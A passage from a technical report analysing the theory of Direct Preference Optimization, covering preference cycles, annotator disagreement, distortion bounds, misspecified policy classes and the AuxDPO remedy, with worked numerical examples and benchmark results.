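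Another experiment deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning the model on the dispreferred responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO and CPO were then run on the remainder. The violation rate rose to 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0%, respectively. Under a newer judge, DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.23, 15.48 and 15.98, compared with 27.60, 27.35 and 24.34 for CPO. This is good evidence that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor. The δ identity also predicts this result for any method that keeps the original penalty, including RLHF.

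A simpler repair than CPO is to run ordinary DPO with every negative δ(π_ref) in the loss replaced by zero, which removes the negative targets that are the problem according to the theory. This gave a length-controlled win rate of 23.86, ten points below CPO's 33.97 under the same judge. If negative targets were the main reason for DPO's weaker scores, removing them should have recovered much of the difference. CPO's advantage more likely comes from some other effect of the margin, such as the stronger push it gives to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

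## Preferences that no single reward function can explain

So far, this report has assumed that labellers' choices come from a reward function, and has examined what DPO does with it. Real preferences may not come from any reward function. A reward function can explain them only if the choice probabilities for different pairs are consistent with each other.

Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds are differences between rewards, so for any three responses a, b and c to one prompt they cancel on the way round the triangle:

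log-odds(a ≻ b) + log-odds(b ≻ c) + log-odds(c ≻ a) = 0

Suppose labellers prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 60% of the time. The log-odds of each preference are 0.405, so they sum to 1.22 around the cycle, but any single reward function in DPO's preference model would make them sum to zero. If the three pairs occur equally often, each response wins as often as the others, and the best fit gives all three the same score. The implicit rewards are then all zero, so DPO leaves the policy at the reference. The loss stays at 0.693, although a predictor that fit each pair separately would reach 0.673.

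Leaving the policy unchanged is a defensible response to a perfectly symmetric cycle, but DPO does this only if every pair is compared equally often. If a and b are compared ten times as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting scores are 0.17 for a, 0 for c and −0.17 for b. At β = 0.1, DPO then multiplies the probability of a relative to c by 5.6, even though labellers prefer c to a 60% of the time.

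Preferences can also break the rule without any cycle. Suppose labellers prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each 70% of the time. A pool of labellers who know the right order but click at random 60% of the time would produce exactly this pattern. Under Bradley-Terry the odds along a chain multiply, so the first two figures require odds of 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4 for the last pair, or 84%. With balanced data the best fit is a compromise:

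| Pair | Labellers | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a over b | 70% | 64% |
| b over c | 70% | 64% |
| a over c | 70% | 76% |

The fit gets the direction of every preference right but the strengths wrong, and a small β magnifies the error. At β = 0.1, the fit multiplies the ratio of a's probability to c's by about 100,000, whereas fitting the labels on that pair alone would multiply it by about 4,800.

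### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues use the triangle sum to measure how far preferences are from Bradley-Terry. They draw three responses independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons, add the log-odds around the triangle, and square the sum. The triangle-curl, I, is the average of this square over prompts and triples.

By their Theorem 7, I is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, ignoring cases of probability zero. The cancellation above shows that I is zero under a Bradley-Terry model. To prove the converse, they score each response by its average log-odds against a randomly drawn response. If every triangle sums to zero, differences between these scores reproduce the log-odds of every pair. Otherwise, the scores still give the best additive approximation in squared error, with a mean squared error of I/3.

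Theorem 9 connects this to the DPO loss. The excess risk is the gap between the population loss and the lowest loss that a predictor free to treat each pair separately could reach. With no restriction on the scores, the smallest excess risk is at most I/24. In both examples this bound is close to the truth (the calculation counts repeated draws of the same response, which contribute nothing):

| Example | Triangle-curl | Upper bound, I/24 | Actual excess risk |
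| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% cycle | 0.329 | 0.0137 | 0.0134 |
| 70% consistent order | 0.160 | 0.0066 | 0.0056 |

The lower bound, δ²I/6, requires the extra assumption that all true and predicted preference probabilities lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. For the cycle, taking δ just under 0.4 gives a bound of 0.0088. The bound weakens quickly as more confident predictions are allowed. If scores may range from −5 to 5, δ must be below 0.00005, and the coefficient δ²/6 drops below one in a billion.

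The lower bound on excess risk is proportional to I only under this assumption, but some positive lower bound exists without it. If scores could bring the excess risk arbitrarily close to zero, their predicted log-odds would converge to the true log-odds. Predicted log-odds always sum to zero around a triangle, so the true log-odds would also have to sum to zero.

Theorems 11 and 12 then bound the excess risk of a trained network by a sum of three errors:

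- **Structural error**, at most I/24, depends only on the preferences and on which responses the data compare.
- **Approximation error** arises when the network cannot reproduce the best additive scores.
- **Estimation error** comes from finite data. It shrinks with more comparisons and can grow with the size of the network.

A larger network can fit the best scores more closely, which removes the second error. But it still gives each response a single score, so the score differences around any cycle of three responses sum to zero, no matter how complex the network is. More data doesn't help with the first error either.

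The networks in these theorems differ from a language model trained with DPO. Wills and colleagues use a separate network to compute a score, then build the policy by tilting the reference policy with that score and normalizing with the partition function. The structural part of the theorems holds for any policy, so it applies to a transformer, but the rate at which approximation error shrinks does not carry over.

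### Contextual preference accuracy

Wills and colleagues use contextual preference accuracy (CPA) to describe what a low loss implies about the policy. CPA is the share of comparisons in which the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. Comparisons with no change count as half. CPA is the population version of the reward accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured. A standard result on logistic loss shows that CPA falls short of its maximum by at most √(2 × excess risk).

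The two examples show how loosely misfit and CPA can be connected. In the 70% example, the fit orders all three pairs correctly, so CPA is at its maximum, although the inequality would allow a shortfall of 11 percentage points. In the cycle, DPO's equal scores get half credit on every pair, for a CPA of 50%. Ranking a first, b second and c third would match the majority on two pairs and miss on one, for a CPA of 53.3%, so the policy with the lowest DPO loss does not have the highest CPA. The theorem that minimising the loss also maximises CPA covers only predictors that can treat each pair separately, which no policy can do here.

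Like reward accuracy, CPA gives full credit to a policy that still makes the worse response more likely than the better one, provided the gap has narrowed. It can also give full credit when both responses have become less likely. The size of a change does not affect the score, so CPA does not reflect the twentyfold overshoot in the 70% example. Wills and colleagues state that a high CPA does not by itself show that the generated text has improved.

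### What the data encode

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the dataset instead of a theory of how labellers choose. It defines a pair's preference probability as the share of its appearances in the data in which the first response is preferred. Theorem 5.2 writes the Bradley-Terry loss, much as Dumoulin and colleagues did, in terms of the KL divergence between these probabilities and the predicted ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears. When no reward function fits the probabilities, training finds the one whose predictions are closest under those weights, which is why oversampling one pair of the cycle changed the scores.

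They tested this on 16 synthetic items with a small neural network. One set of comparisons followed a Bradley-Terry model, and the other followed a distorted version built to have the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the network came close to those scores in both cases, with root-mean-square errors of 0.098 and 0.073. Its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second, where even the best-fitting scores could not reproduce the preferences.

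Another of their results gives a condition under which Bradley-Terry holds automatically. If the preferred responses in a dataset come from one distribution p₊ and the dispreferred responses come independently from another distribution p₋, the preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with reward log(p₊/p₋). A common shortcut meets this condition by having a strong model write the preferred responses and a weak model write the dispreferred ones. The triangle-curl is then zero, but the reward measures only how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce a given response.

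Putting this reward into the formula for π\* gives DPO's optimal policy for such data. If the weak model is also the reference policy and β = 1, that policy is exactly the strong model. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the ratio p₊/p₋ to the tenth power, so the optimal policy exaggerates every difference between the strong model and the weak one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the independence condition fails when someone produces the preferred response by editing the dispreferred one, and that Bradley-Terry may then be a poor model of the data.

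They also studied how fast the fit improves with more data. Their error bound depends on the gaps between true scores and on "connectivity", which measures how well the compared pairs determine score differences among the responses that matter at test time. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate (82.2%), followed by the one trained on Stanford Human Preferences (78.4%), which had the highest connectivity but the smallest gaps. With only four datasets, the experiment illustrates the bound more than it tests it.

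### Annotators who disagree

A pool of labellers may have no consistent reward function even if each labeller has one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions the labeller followed.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to preferences that no single reward function can explain provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against all the others. If all pairs are equally common, the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores and the win rates rank the responses in the same order. In DPO, the scores are the implicit rewards, so this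 order determines which responses gain most relative to the reference policy.

The motivating example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few users who need it.

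The following version uses invented numbers. The chatbot can leave the grant out, mention it briefly or explain it in full. Each student chooses between two responses according to a Bradley-Terry model with the utilities shown. All pairs appear equally often, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

| | Leave out | Mention | Explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility, high-income students (75%) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
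| Utility, low-income students (25%) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Average utility | 0.75 | 1.63 | 2.50 |
| Borda count (average win rate against the other two) | 50.8% | 50.0% | 49.2% |
| Policy after DPO, β = 0.1 | 41% | 33% | 26% |

In the pooled labels, mentioning the grant beats leaving it out 53% of the time, explaining it beats mentioning it 53% of the time, and leaving it out beats explaining it 55% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, even though the two groups have straightforward, opposite orders. DPO follows the Borda count, which ranks the options in the reverse order of average utility, so average utility falls from 1.63 under the reference policy to 1.50 after training. With average utility as the reward and the same β, the optimal policy would explain the grant more than 99.9% of the time.

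The logistic function causes the loss of information. A low-income student who gains 5 from a response picks it 99.3% of the time, and one who gains 10 picks it 99.995% of the time, so their votes are practically the same. The majority's mild preferences lie on the steep part of the curve, where doubling the difference from 0.5 to 1 raises the probability from 62% to 73%.

Average utility is a disputable goal. It requires comparing one person's utility with another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also find that, under weak conditions, Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. Ordinary inattention may add noise of this kind, but a disagreement about values does not, because it affects some responses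 much more than others.

A better algorithm cannot fix the problem in general. Their Theorem 3.4 shows that, even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, any method that outputs a single utility function will misorder average utilities for some population. Under Borda count, voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, so by analogy, labellers who want to steer a model may have a reason to lie.

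### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify the worst case in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. A training method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy can achieve within the same KL limit, divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. A user prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where k measures how decisive users are. The paper writes β for k, but this β is unrelated to the KL weight.

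Their first result applies to every method that sees one comparison per user. Imagine a small minority who value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority value the special response at 0 and everything else at some tiny amount. One can choose the sizes of the groups so that every pair splits 50–50. The labels are then coin flips, and nothing in them identifies the special response, although its average utility is higher by a factor of

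(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

If people choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, k is 4.6 and the factor is 2.34. Evaluating their bounds at this k gives:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | more than 2.34, at most 5.5 | can grow exponentially with k |

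Nash learning from human feedback doesn't fit a reward function. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the KL limit. In the grant example, with no KL limit, this policy would choose the three responses with probabilities 0.28, 0.43 and 0.28. That gives an average utility of 1.63, no better than the reference policy but better than DPO.

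The exponential growth in the last cell comes from a mismatch between the responses that people compare and the responses that the policy can produce. In an example with k = 4.6, a 4% minority values response b at 1 and the others at 0, while the majority values c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. Average utility is 0.21 for a and 0.04 for b, and people prefer a to b 70% of the time. Both rarely beat c, but b does so slightly more often (4.9% of the time, against 4.6% for a) because its few supporters prefer it strongly. If c appears 200 times as often as a or b in the comparisons, the comparisons with c dominate the fit and b gets a higher reward than a.

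Without a KL limit this would be harmless, because the policy would move to c. But if the reference policy almost never produces c, a KL limit leaves a choice between a and b, and RLHF and DPO shift towards b, the response with a fifth of the utility. Gölz and colleagues point out that many near-copies of c would have the same effect as one very common c, so a dataset full of similar responses could also cause the problem.

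These are worst cases, and we can infer little about typical data from them. When the two compared responses are not drawn independently of each other, the distortion of RLHF has no upper bound for a fixed k. The exponential example, however, relies on compared responses that look very different from the reference policy's output. Their paper leaves open how bad the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, which is a common way to collect data.

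### Does a richer representation make matters worse?

A reward model can give different scores only to responses that its internal representation distinguishes. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that this creates a trade-off. They split the excess risk exactly into embedding loss and agreement cost. Embedding loss is the information lost because the representation merges responses that people distinguish. Agreement cost is the remaining misfit between a single reward function and the preferences as they appear through that representation. A finer representation reduces embedding loss, but it can increase agreement cost by exposing preference cycles that a coarser one had averaged away.

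The split is correct, but it does not imply that a richer representation can be worse. If the finer representation keeps every distinction that the coarser one made, as they assume in their theory, any reward function built on the coarser one is still available. The lowest achievable excess risk therefore cannot rise.

Dong and colleagues' opening example shows this. Three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. A coarse representation merges the first and third responses, and a fine one separates all three. The best reward function has an excess risk of 0.038 in both cases, all of it counted as embedding loss under the coarse representation and as agreement cost under the fine one. They prove that a lower bound on one part falls while a lower bound on the other rises.

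The bound on agreement cost also applies only to reward functions whose predictions are no more extreme than the labellers' preferences. The paper calls this condition mild, but it excludes the best fit in the 70% example, which predicts 76% for a pair where the labellers' preference is 70%. The DPO version of the bound has a separate error, because it multiplies the mean squared embedding error by 8 when the inequality it relies on gives 2. For the 60% cycle with all three responses merged, a factor of 8 would put the minimum excess risk at 0.053, four times its actual value.

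In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the representation became finer. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. With nested representations, a fully optimised reward function could not produce that minimum, so it probably reflects how the scores were fitted. The DPO experiments averaged a fixed policy's implicit rewards over the responses that each representation merged. Because the policy was not retrained, these experiments leave open how DPO training would respond to a richer model.

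### What DPO shares with RLHF, and where they part

RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model and perfect optimisation gives the same fitted scores and policies as DPO in every case in this section. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that the two methods have the same optimum even when no reward function fits the preferences exactly. The limits involving triangle-curl, Borda count and distortion therefore come from fitting one Bradley-Terry score to pooled comparisons, and replacing DPO with RLHF does not avoid them.

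Unlike DPO, RLHF has a separate reward model, which engineers can inspect or replace before they train a policy. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get harmful output. A standard model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

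Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each response, which is wide where labellers disagree. Ranking responses by the mean of this distribution did not help, with rates of 30.5% and 32.1% for their two variants. Ranking them by a pessimistic estimate, the distribution's 1st percentile, cut these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66% for both variants, against 68% for the standard model. They did not train a chatbot with these rewards, so the evidence concerns only the reward model.

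Ordinary DPO cannot represent such a distribution, because the policy's probabilities determine a single implicit reward for each response. Direct methods can still handle disagreement by training more than one policy, but someone then has to decide which policy each user gets. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) learn a set of reward functions or policies meant to include a good one for each group, without labels for who belongs to which group.

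## When the model cannot represent the optimal policy

Even if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, there may be no setting of a network's weights that produces π\*, the policy that maximises reward under the KL penalty. In that case, the second condition of the original proof fails. The limits in the previous section apply to both DPO and RLHF, but here the two methods can produce different policies, because each approximates π\* differently.

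A policy class that contains every possible distribution is called tabular, because it works like a table with a separately adjustable entry for every prompt and response. No real network has enough weights for this. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10^51 possible ten-token responses, while Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 × 10^9 weights. The probabilities of all these responses depend on the same weights, so a training step that makes one refusal more likely usually makes others more likely, including refusals to other prompts.

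The identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*) still holds for every policy the network can represent. With an accurate reward and perfect optimisation, RLHF therefore finds the representable policy with the lowest KL(π ‖ π\*), averaged over prompts. DPO instead minimises the mismatch between predicted and actual label probabilities. Both quantities are lowest at π\*, but their minimisers generally differ when the network cannot represent π\*.

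### Capacity limits, early stopping and weight decay

In Theorem 3 of *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) state that the DPO and RLHF minimisers can differ when the policies that training can reach are restricted. The restriction can come from limited capacity, from early stopping, which leaves only the policies within a certain number of gradient steps, or from weight decay, which penalises large weights.

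The proof assumes that each prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and that β = 1. The RLHF loss then reduces to KL(π ‖ π\*) and the DPO loss to KL(π\* ‖ π). The proof relies on the claim that these two directions of the KL divergence generally have different minimisers under a constraint, but it gives no example of such a constraint. The simplest candidate, which limits the probability of the first response to a single prompt to a fixed range, does not work. Both divergences grow as that probability moves away from its optimum, so both minimisers are at the same end of the range.

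DPO and RLHF can produce different policies when a constraint ties two prompts together. Suppose labellers prefer the first response 50% of the time on one prompt and 99% of the time on another, but the policy network gives the same output for both. DPO averages the percentages and gives the first response a probability of 74.5%. RLHF averages the reward differences, 0 and 4.6, to get 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 90.9%. RLHF has this advantage only if its reward model can distinguish the two prompts. Otherwise it also gives 74.5%.

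Hu and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay on a problem with three responses. They added the same penalty, α times the squared size of the policy's parameters, to the DPO loss and to the RLHF loss with the optimal reward. With α = 0 the trained policies were almost identical, and the distance between them grew as α increased. Some of that distance probably arises because the two losses have different scales, so the same penalty does not constrain both policies equally. For example, multiplying a loss by ten leaves its minimiser unchanged but makes a fixed penalty ten times weaker in comparison.

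Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, develop the same argument and conclude that DPO needs a justification that survives such constraints. Both papers offer one that makes no reference to RLHF. For each preference pair, compute the ratio π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x) under the trained policy and under the reference policy, and raise both to the power β/2. Then treat the two numbers as draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and a shared, unknown variance. Choosing the variance that fits best leaves the loss

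log[ (π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x))^β + (π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x))^β ]

which equals the DPO loss up to a constant. Nobody thinks preference data are Gaussian, and Hu and colleagues say so. They use the derivation to argue that DPO's practical success need not come from its connection to RLHF, and that one should study the loss as people actually use it. That seems right, but the Gaussian derivation gives no reason to expect that minimising the loss produces a good policy. The RLHF derivation did give one, for tabular policies.

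### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyze what DPO finds when the model cannot represent π\*. With m prompt-response pairs, a reward function is a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. Each setting of the model's d weights gives one such point, the implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref), and together these points form a surface with at most d dimensions.

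Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues guarantees that, for a tabular policy, the surface contains an equivalent of every reward function. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan describes tabular models as ones where "you can wiggle each output probability independently of any other probability". For a neural network, d is far smaller than m, so the surface misses almost every point. If it misses the true reward r\*, the problem is misspecified, meaning that r\* is outside the set of answers the method can return.

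Proposition 1 says that DPO then returns the point on the surface that minimises

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL( p\*(y ≻ y′ | x) ‖ p_r(y ≻ y′ | x) )

Here n is the number of comparisons of y and y′ in the data, p\* is the true preference probability, and p_r is the probability that the implicit reward r predicts. Dumoulin and colleagues and Pukdee and colleagues had already written the loss as a KL divergence of this kind. Gopalan and colleagues add the restriction to a surface, which makes DPO a projection of the true reward onto that surface.

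The counts affect the result only when no available reward function fits every pair, as with the preference cycles in the previous section. Here that can happen even though the labellers' preferences are consistent.

The proposition doesn't establish how far the true reward is from the surface. A low-dimensional surface can still pass close to people's actual rewards, because similar responses tend to deserve similar rewards and networks generalise across similar responses. We need an example to show that the projection can cause serious harm.

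### Three responses and one weight

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three responses and rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each changes no preference, so the rewards can be taken as 1, 2 and 0. The second response is the best. The policy has a single weight θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) / (1 + e^θ + e^(−θ))

The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three responses equally likely and gives an expected reward of 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. No value of θ makes both more likely relative to the third, although both have higher rewards than the third.

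The implicit reward differences are 2βθ between the first and second responses, βθ between the first and third, and −βθ between the second and third. The true differences are −1, 1 and 2, so matching them would require βθ to be −0.5, 1 and −2 respectively. DPO has to compromise, and the compromise depends on the counts. With β = 10, the results are:

| Comparisons in the data | θ | Expected reward | J |
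| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost all first against third | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Ten first against third for each one of the other pairs | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Almost all first against second | −0.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Almost all second against third | −0.20 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

In the first row, labellers correctly report that the first response beats the third. The model can fit this only by raising θ, which also makes the best response less likely. The trained policy then favours the second-best response, and its expected reward is lower than before training. When all three pairs are compared equally often, βθ is about −0.43 and DPO moves in the right direction, almost as far as RLHF. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once the first and third responses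 are compared more than about 3.65 times as often as either of those pairs. In the fifth row, DPO moves the policy in the right direction but four times as far as it should, and the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward.

Gopalan and colleagues stress that this happens under ideal conditions. The labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly and are unlimited in number, so there is no sampling noise. The loss is convex in θ, so gradient descent would find its minimum. Every response has a reference probability of one third, so poor coverage doesn't cause the failure either. Multiplying all the counts by a million would not change θ, because only their proportions matter.

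With an accurate reward, RLHF cannot reduce expected reward below the reference policy's on any policy class that contains the reference policy. The reference policy has zero penalty, so its J equals its expected reward. The policy that maximises J has at least as high a J, and since the penalty is never negative, its expected reward is at least as high too. In the example, a reward model with a separate score for each response recovers the rewards from any mixture of comparisons that includes at least two of the three pairs, so the imbalance in the comparisons does not affect the policy. RLHF has this advantage only when the reward model is more flexible than the policy. With a poor reward model, RLHF can do worse than DPO.

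### The local picture for large β

Gopalan and colleagues analyse real networks by assuming that β is large, which keeps the policy close to the reference. Write θ₀ for the reference weights and g(y) for the gradient of log π(y) at θ₀, again for a single prompt. Near θ₀ the implicit reward is approximately β g(y)·(θ − θ₀), so the curved surface is nearly flat there. The labels fix the size of the implicit reward differences, so θ − θ₀ shrinks in proportion to 1/β. The error from ignoring curvature is roughly β times the square of that distance, so it also shrinks in proportion to 1/β.

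A similar approximation gives the RLHF optimum:

θ − θ₀ = (1/β) F⁻¹ Σ π_ref(y) r(y) g(y)

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g(y)g(y)ᵀ under the reference policy, which measures how quickly the policy changes as the weights change. The optimum is reached by a single step of natural policy gradient, an established reinforcement-learning method, with step size 1/β. In the example, g = (1, −1, 0), F = 2/3 and the sum is −1/3, so the optimum is θ = −1/(2β), or −0.05 when β = 10.

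The formula for RLHF also gives the least-squares fit of the implicit reward to the true reward, with each response's squared error weighted by its reference probability. When reward differences are small, DPO is approximately a least-squares fit too, because the KL term for each pair is about one eighth of the squared error in its reward difference. DPO weights these errors by comparison counts instead of reference probabilities.

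The two sets of weights agree if both responses in every pair are independent samples from the reference policy, since the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Such on-policy data should therefore bring DPO close to RLHF even when the model is misspecified. In the example, the reference policy is uniform, so sampling from it would produce equal counts. DPO's βθ of −0.43 is then close to RLHF's −0.5, and the remaining gap comes from the curvature of the logistic function.

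"Balanced" data here means data that match the reference policy. When the reference is skewed, DPO can reduce the expected reward even if the counts are equal. For example, at θ₀ = 2, the reference gives the three responses probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12, and DPO with equal counts lowers θ by 0.43/β. At β = 1, this reduces the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.87. For large β, RLHF would instead raise θ by 0.44/β, and DPO on pairs sampled from this reference would raise it by 0.43/β.

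Gopalan and colleagues assume that pairs come from the reference policy, but their example uses counts that such sampling would not produce. This weakens the example as a criticism of DPO on pairs freshly sampled from that policy, but it remains relevant to DPO on existing datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from various other models.

### What changes at practical values of β

Practitioners commonly use a β of about 0.1, as Hu and colleagues did when they trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF. An implicit reward difference of 1 then requires the log-ratio to change by 10. The linear approximation may still hold for DPO, because a change of 10 over a 300-token response is only about 0.03 per token, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights very little.

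The approximation for RLHF is more fragile because it replaces an average over the trained policy's responses with one over the reference policy's responses. A log-ratio change of 10 multiplies relative probabilities by about 22,000, so the two policies may generate quite different text.

The three-response example can be solved exactly at any β. Its log-ratios are exactly linear in θ, so DPO's solution needs no approximation. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the results are:

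| β | DPO: θ | DPO: expected reward | RLHF: θ from the local formula | RLHF: exact θ | RLHF: expected reward at the exact θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.97 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | −5 | −20 | 2.00 |

DPO still fails at small β, but in a different way. At β = 0.1, DPO's policy almost always produces the first response, so its expected reward is about the same as before training. RLHF's policy almost always produces the best response and has twice the expected reward. The local formula gets the direction right in all three cases, but its θ is too small by a factor of two at β = 1 and four at β = 0.1. In a model with billions of weights, even the direction could be wrong, because the best policy may be too far from the reference for gradients computed at the reference to be a good guide.

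The proof that the approximation error shrinks also assumes that the set of candidate rewards is bounded. This is reasonable if comparisons connect all of a prompt's responses to one another. But in a typical dataset, each response appears in one pair and most possible responses appear in none, so the labels alone put no bound on many of the rewards.

### AuxDPO and the null space

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, starts from the fact that a limited policy cannot respond to every aspect of a reward. By the local formula, two reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy if their difference a(y) satisfies

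Σ π_ref(y) a(y) g(y) = 0

The functions that satisfy this equation form the null space. In the example, a function a satisfies it if a is equal for the first two responses. Adding 5 to both of their rewards would leave RLHF's θ unchanged, because changing the single weight can raise the probability of one of these responses only by lowering the other's.

The true reward therefore splits into two parts:

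(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The first part is an implicit reward that the policy can represent, with βθ = −0.5. The second part lies in the null space and has no effect on the RLHF solution, but it does affect the labels. The first response beats the third only because the second part adds 1.5 to a difference that would otherwise be −0.5. DPO can fit those labels only by changing θ, so it moves θ in the wrong direction.

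AuxDPO adds variables that can absorb the second part. Each response in the dataset gets its own trainable offset a, and the loss becomes

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r̂_θ(y_w) − r̂_θ(y_l) + a_w − a_l ) + λ ‖ (1/2n) Σ (a_w g_w + a_l g_l) ‖²

The sums run over the n pairs, and the penalty pushes the offsets towards the null space. After training, one discards the offsets and keeps the policy. Under the linear approximation, the policy and the offsets together can represent any reward, so they can fit every pair exactly and the counts no longer affect the result.

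Gopalan and colleagues confirmed this on the three-response problem, with results that match β = 1:

| Comparisons in the data | DPO: θ | DPO: expected reward | AuxDPO: θ | AuxDPO: expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten first against third for each one of the other pairs | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 1.20 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43 | 1.17 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

AuxDPO finds the same θ from both datasets, as intended, but that value is −0.50, the answer from the local formula. The exact RLHF optimum at β = 1 is about −1.0, with an expected reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves only half as far as it should.

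Language models raise a more serious difficulty. Gopalan and colleagues note that the number of pairs is typically far smaller than the number of weights. The gradients of the 2n responses are then usually linearly independent, so the penalty is exactly zero only when every offset is zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. For large models, the method imposes the condition on one batch at a time, which makes linear independence even more likely. The implementation adds a small bonus for large offsets to keep them from vanishing, and caps each at 1 in absolute value. The learned offsets are therefore probably not strictly in the null space. They act more like an adjustable margin on each pair.

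Independent gradients also mean that, in the local approximation, the network can fit any set of rewards on its training responses. The conflict between pairs in the three-response example would then not arise within the training set. That conflict requires more comparisons than the weights can fit separately, and UltraFeedback's roughly 340,000 pairs are far fewer than 8 billion weights. Misspecification can still affect how the policy generalises, but the projection formula assumes unlimited data, so it is only a loose guide in this case.

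The penalty also uses the responses in the dataset to estimate an average under the reference policy, which is sound only if those responses come from that policy. If they do, and the pairs are independent, plain DPO is already close to the local RLHF solution.

### What the AuxDPO experiments show

Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO and two variants of it. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed target, and DPOP adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. One set of runs trained on UltraFeedback. The other trained on 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions, with the correct answer as the preferred response and a wrong answer as the dispreferred one. These are the percentages of test questions answered correctly:

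| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO outscored DPO by 12 points after training on UltraFeedback and by 5 points after training on the exam questions. In the UltraFeedback runs, DPO scored below the original model in five of the ten subjects listed, including law and history, while AuxDPO scored above the original model in all ten. Smaller models showed a similar pattern in ranking accuracy, the measure that Chen and colleagues used. When Qwen3-0.6B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench v2, DPO lowered ranking accuracy by 8% relative to the original model and AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

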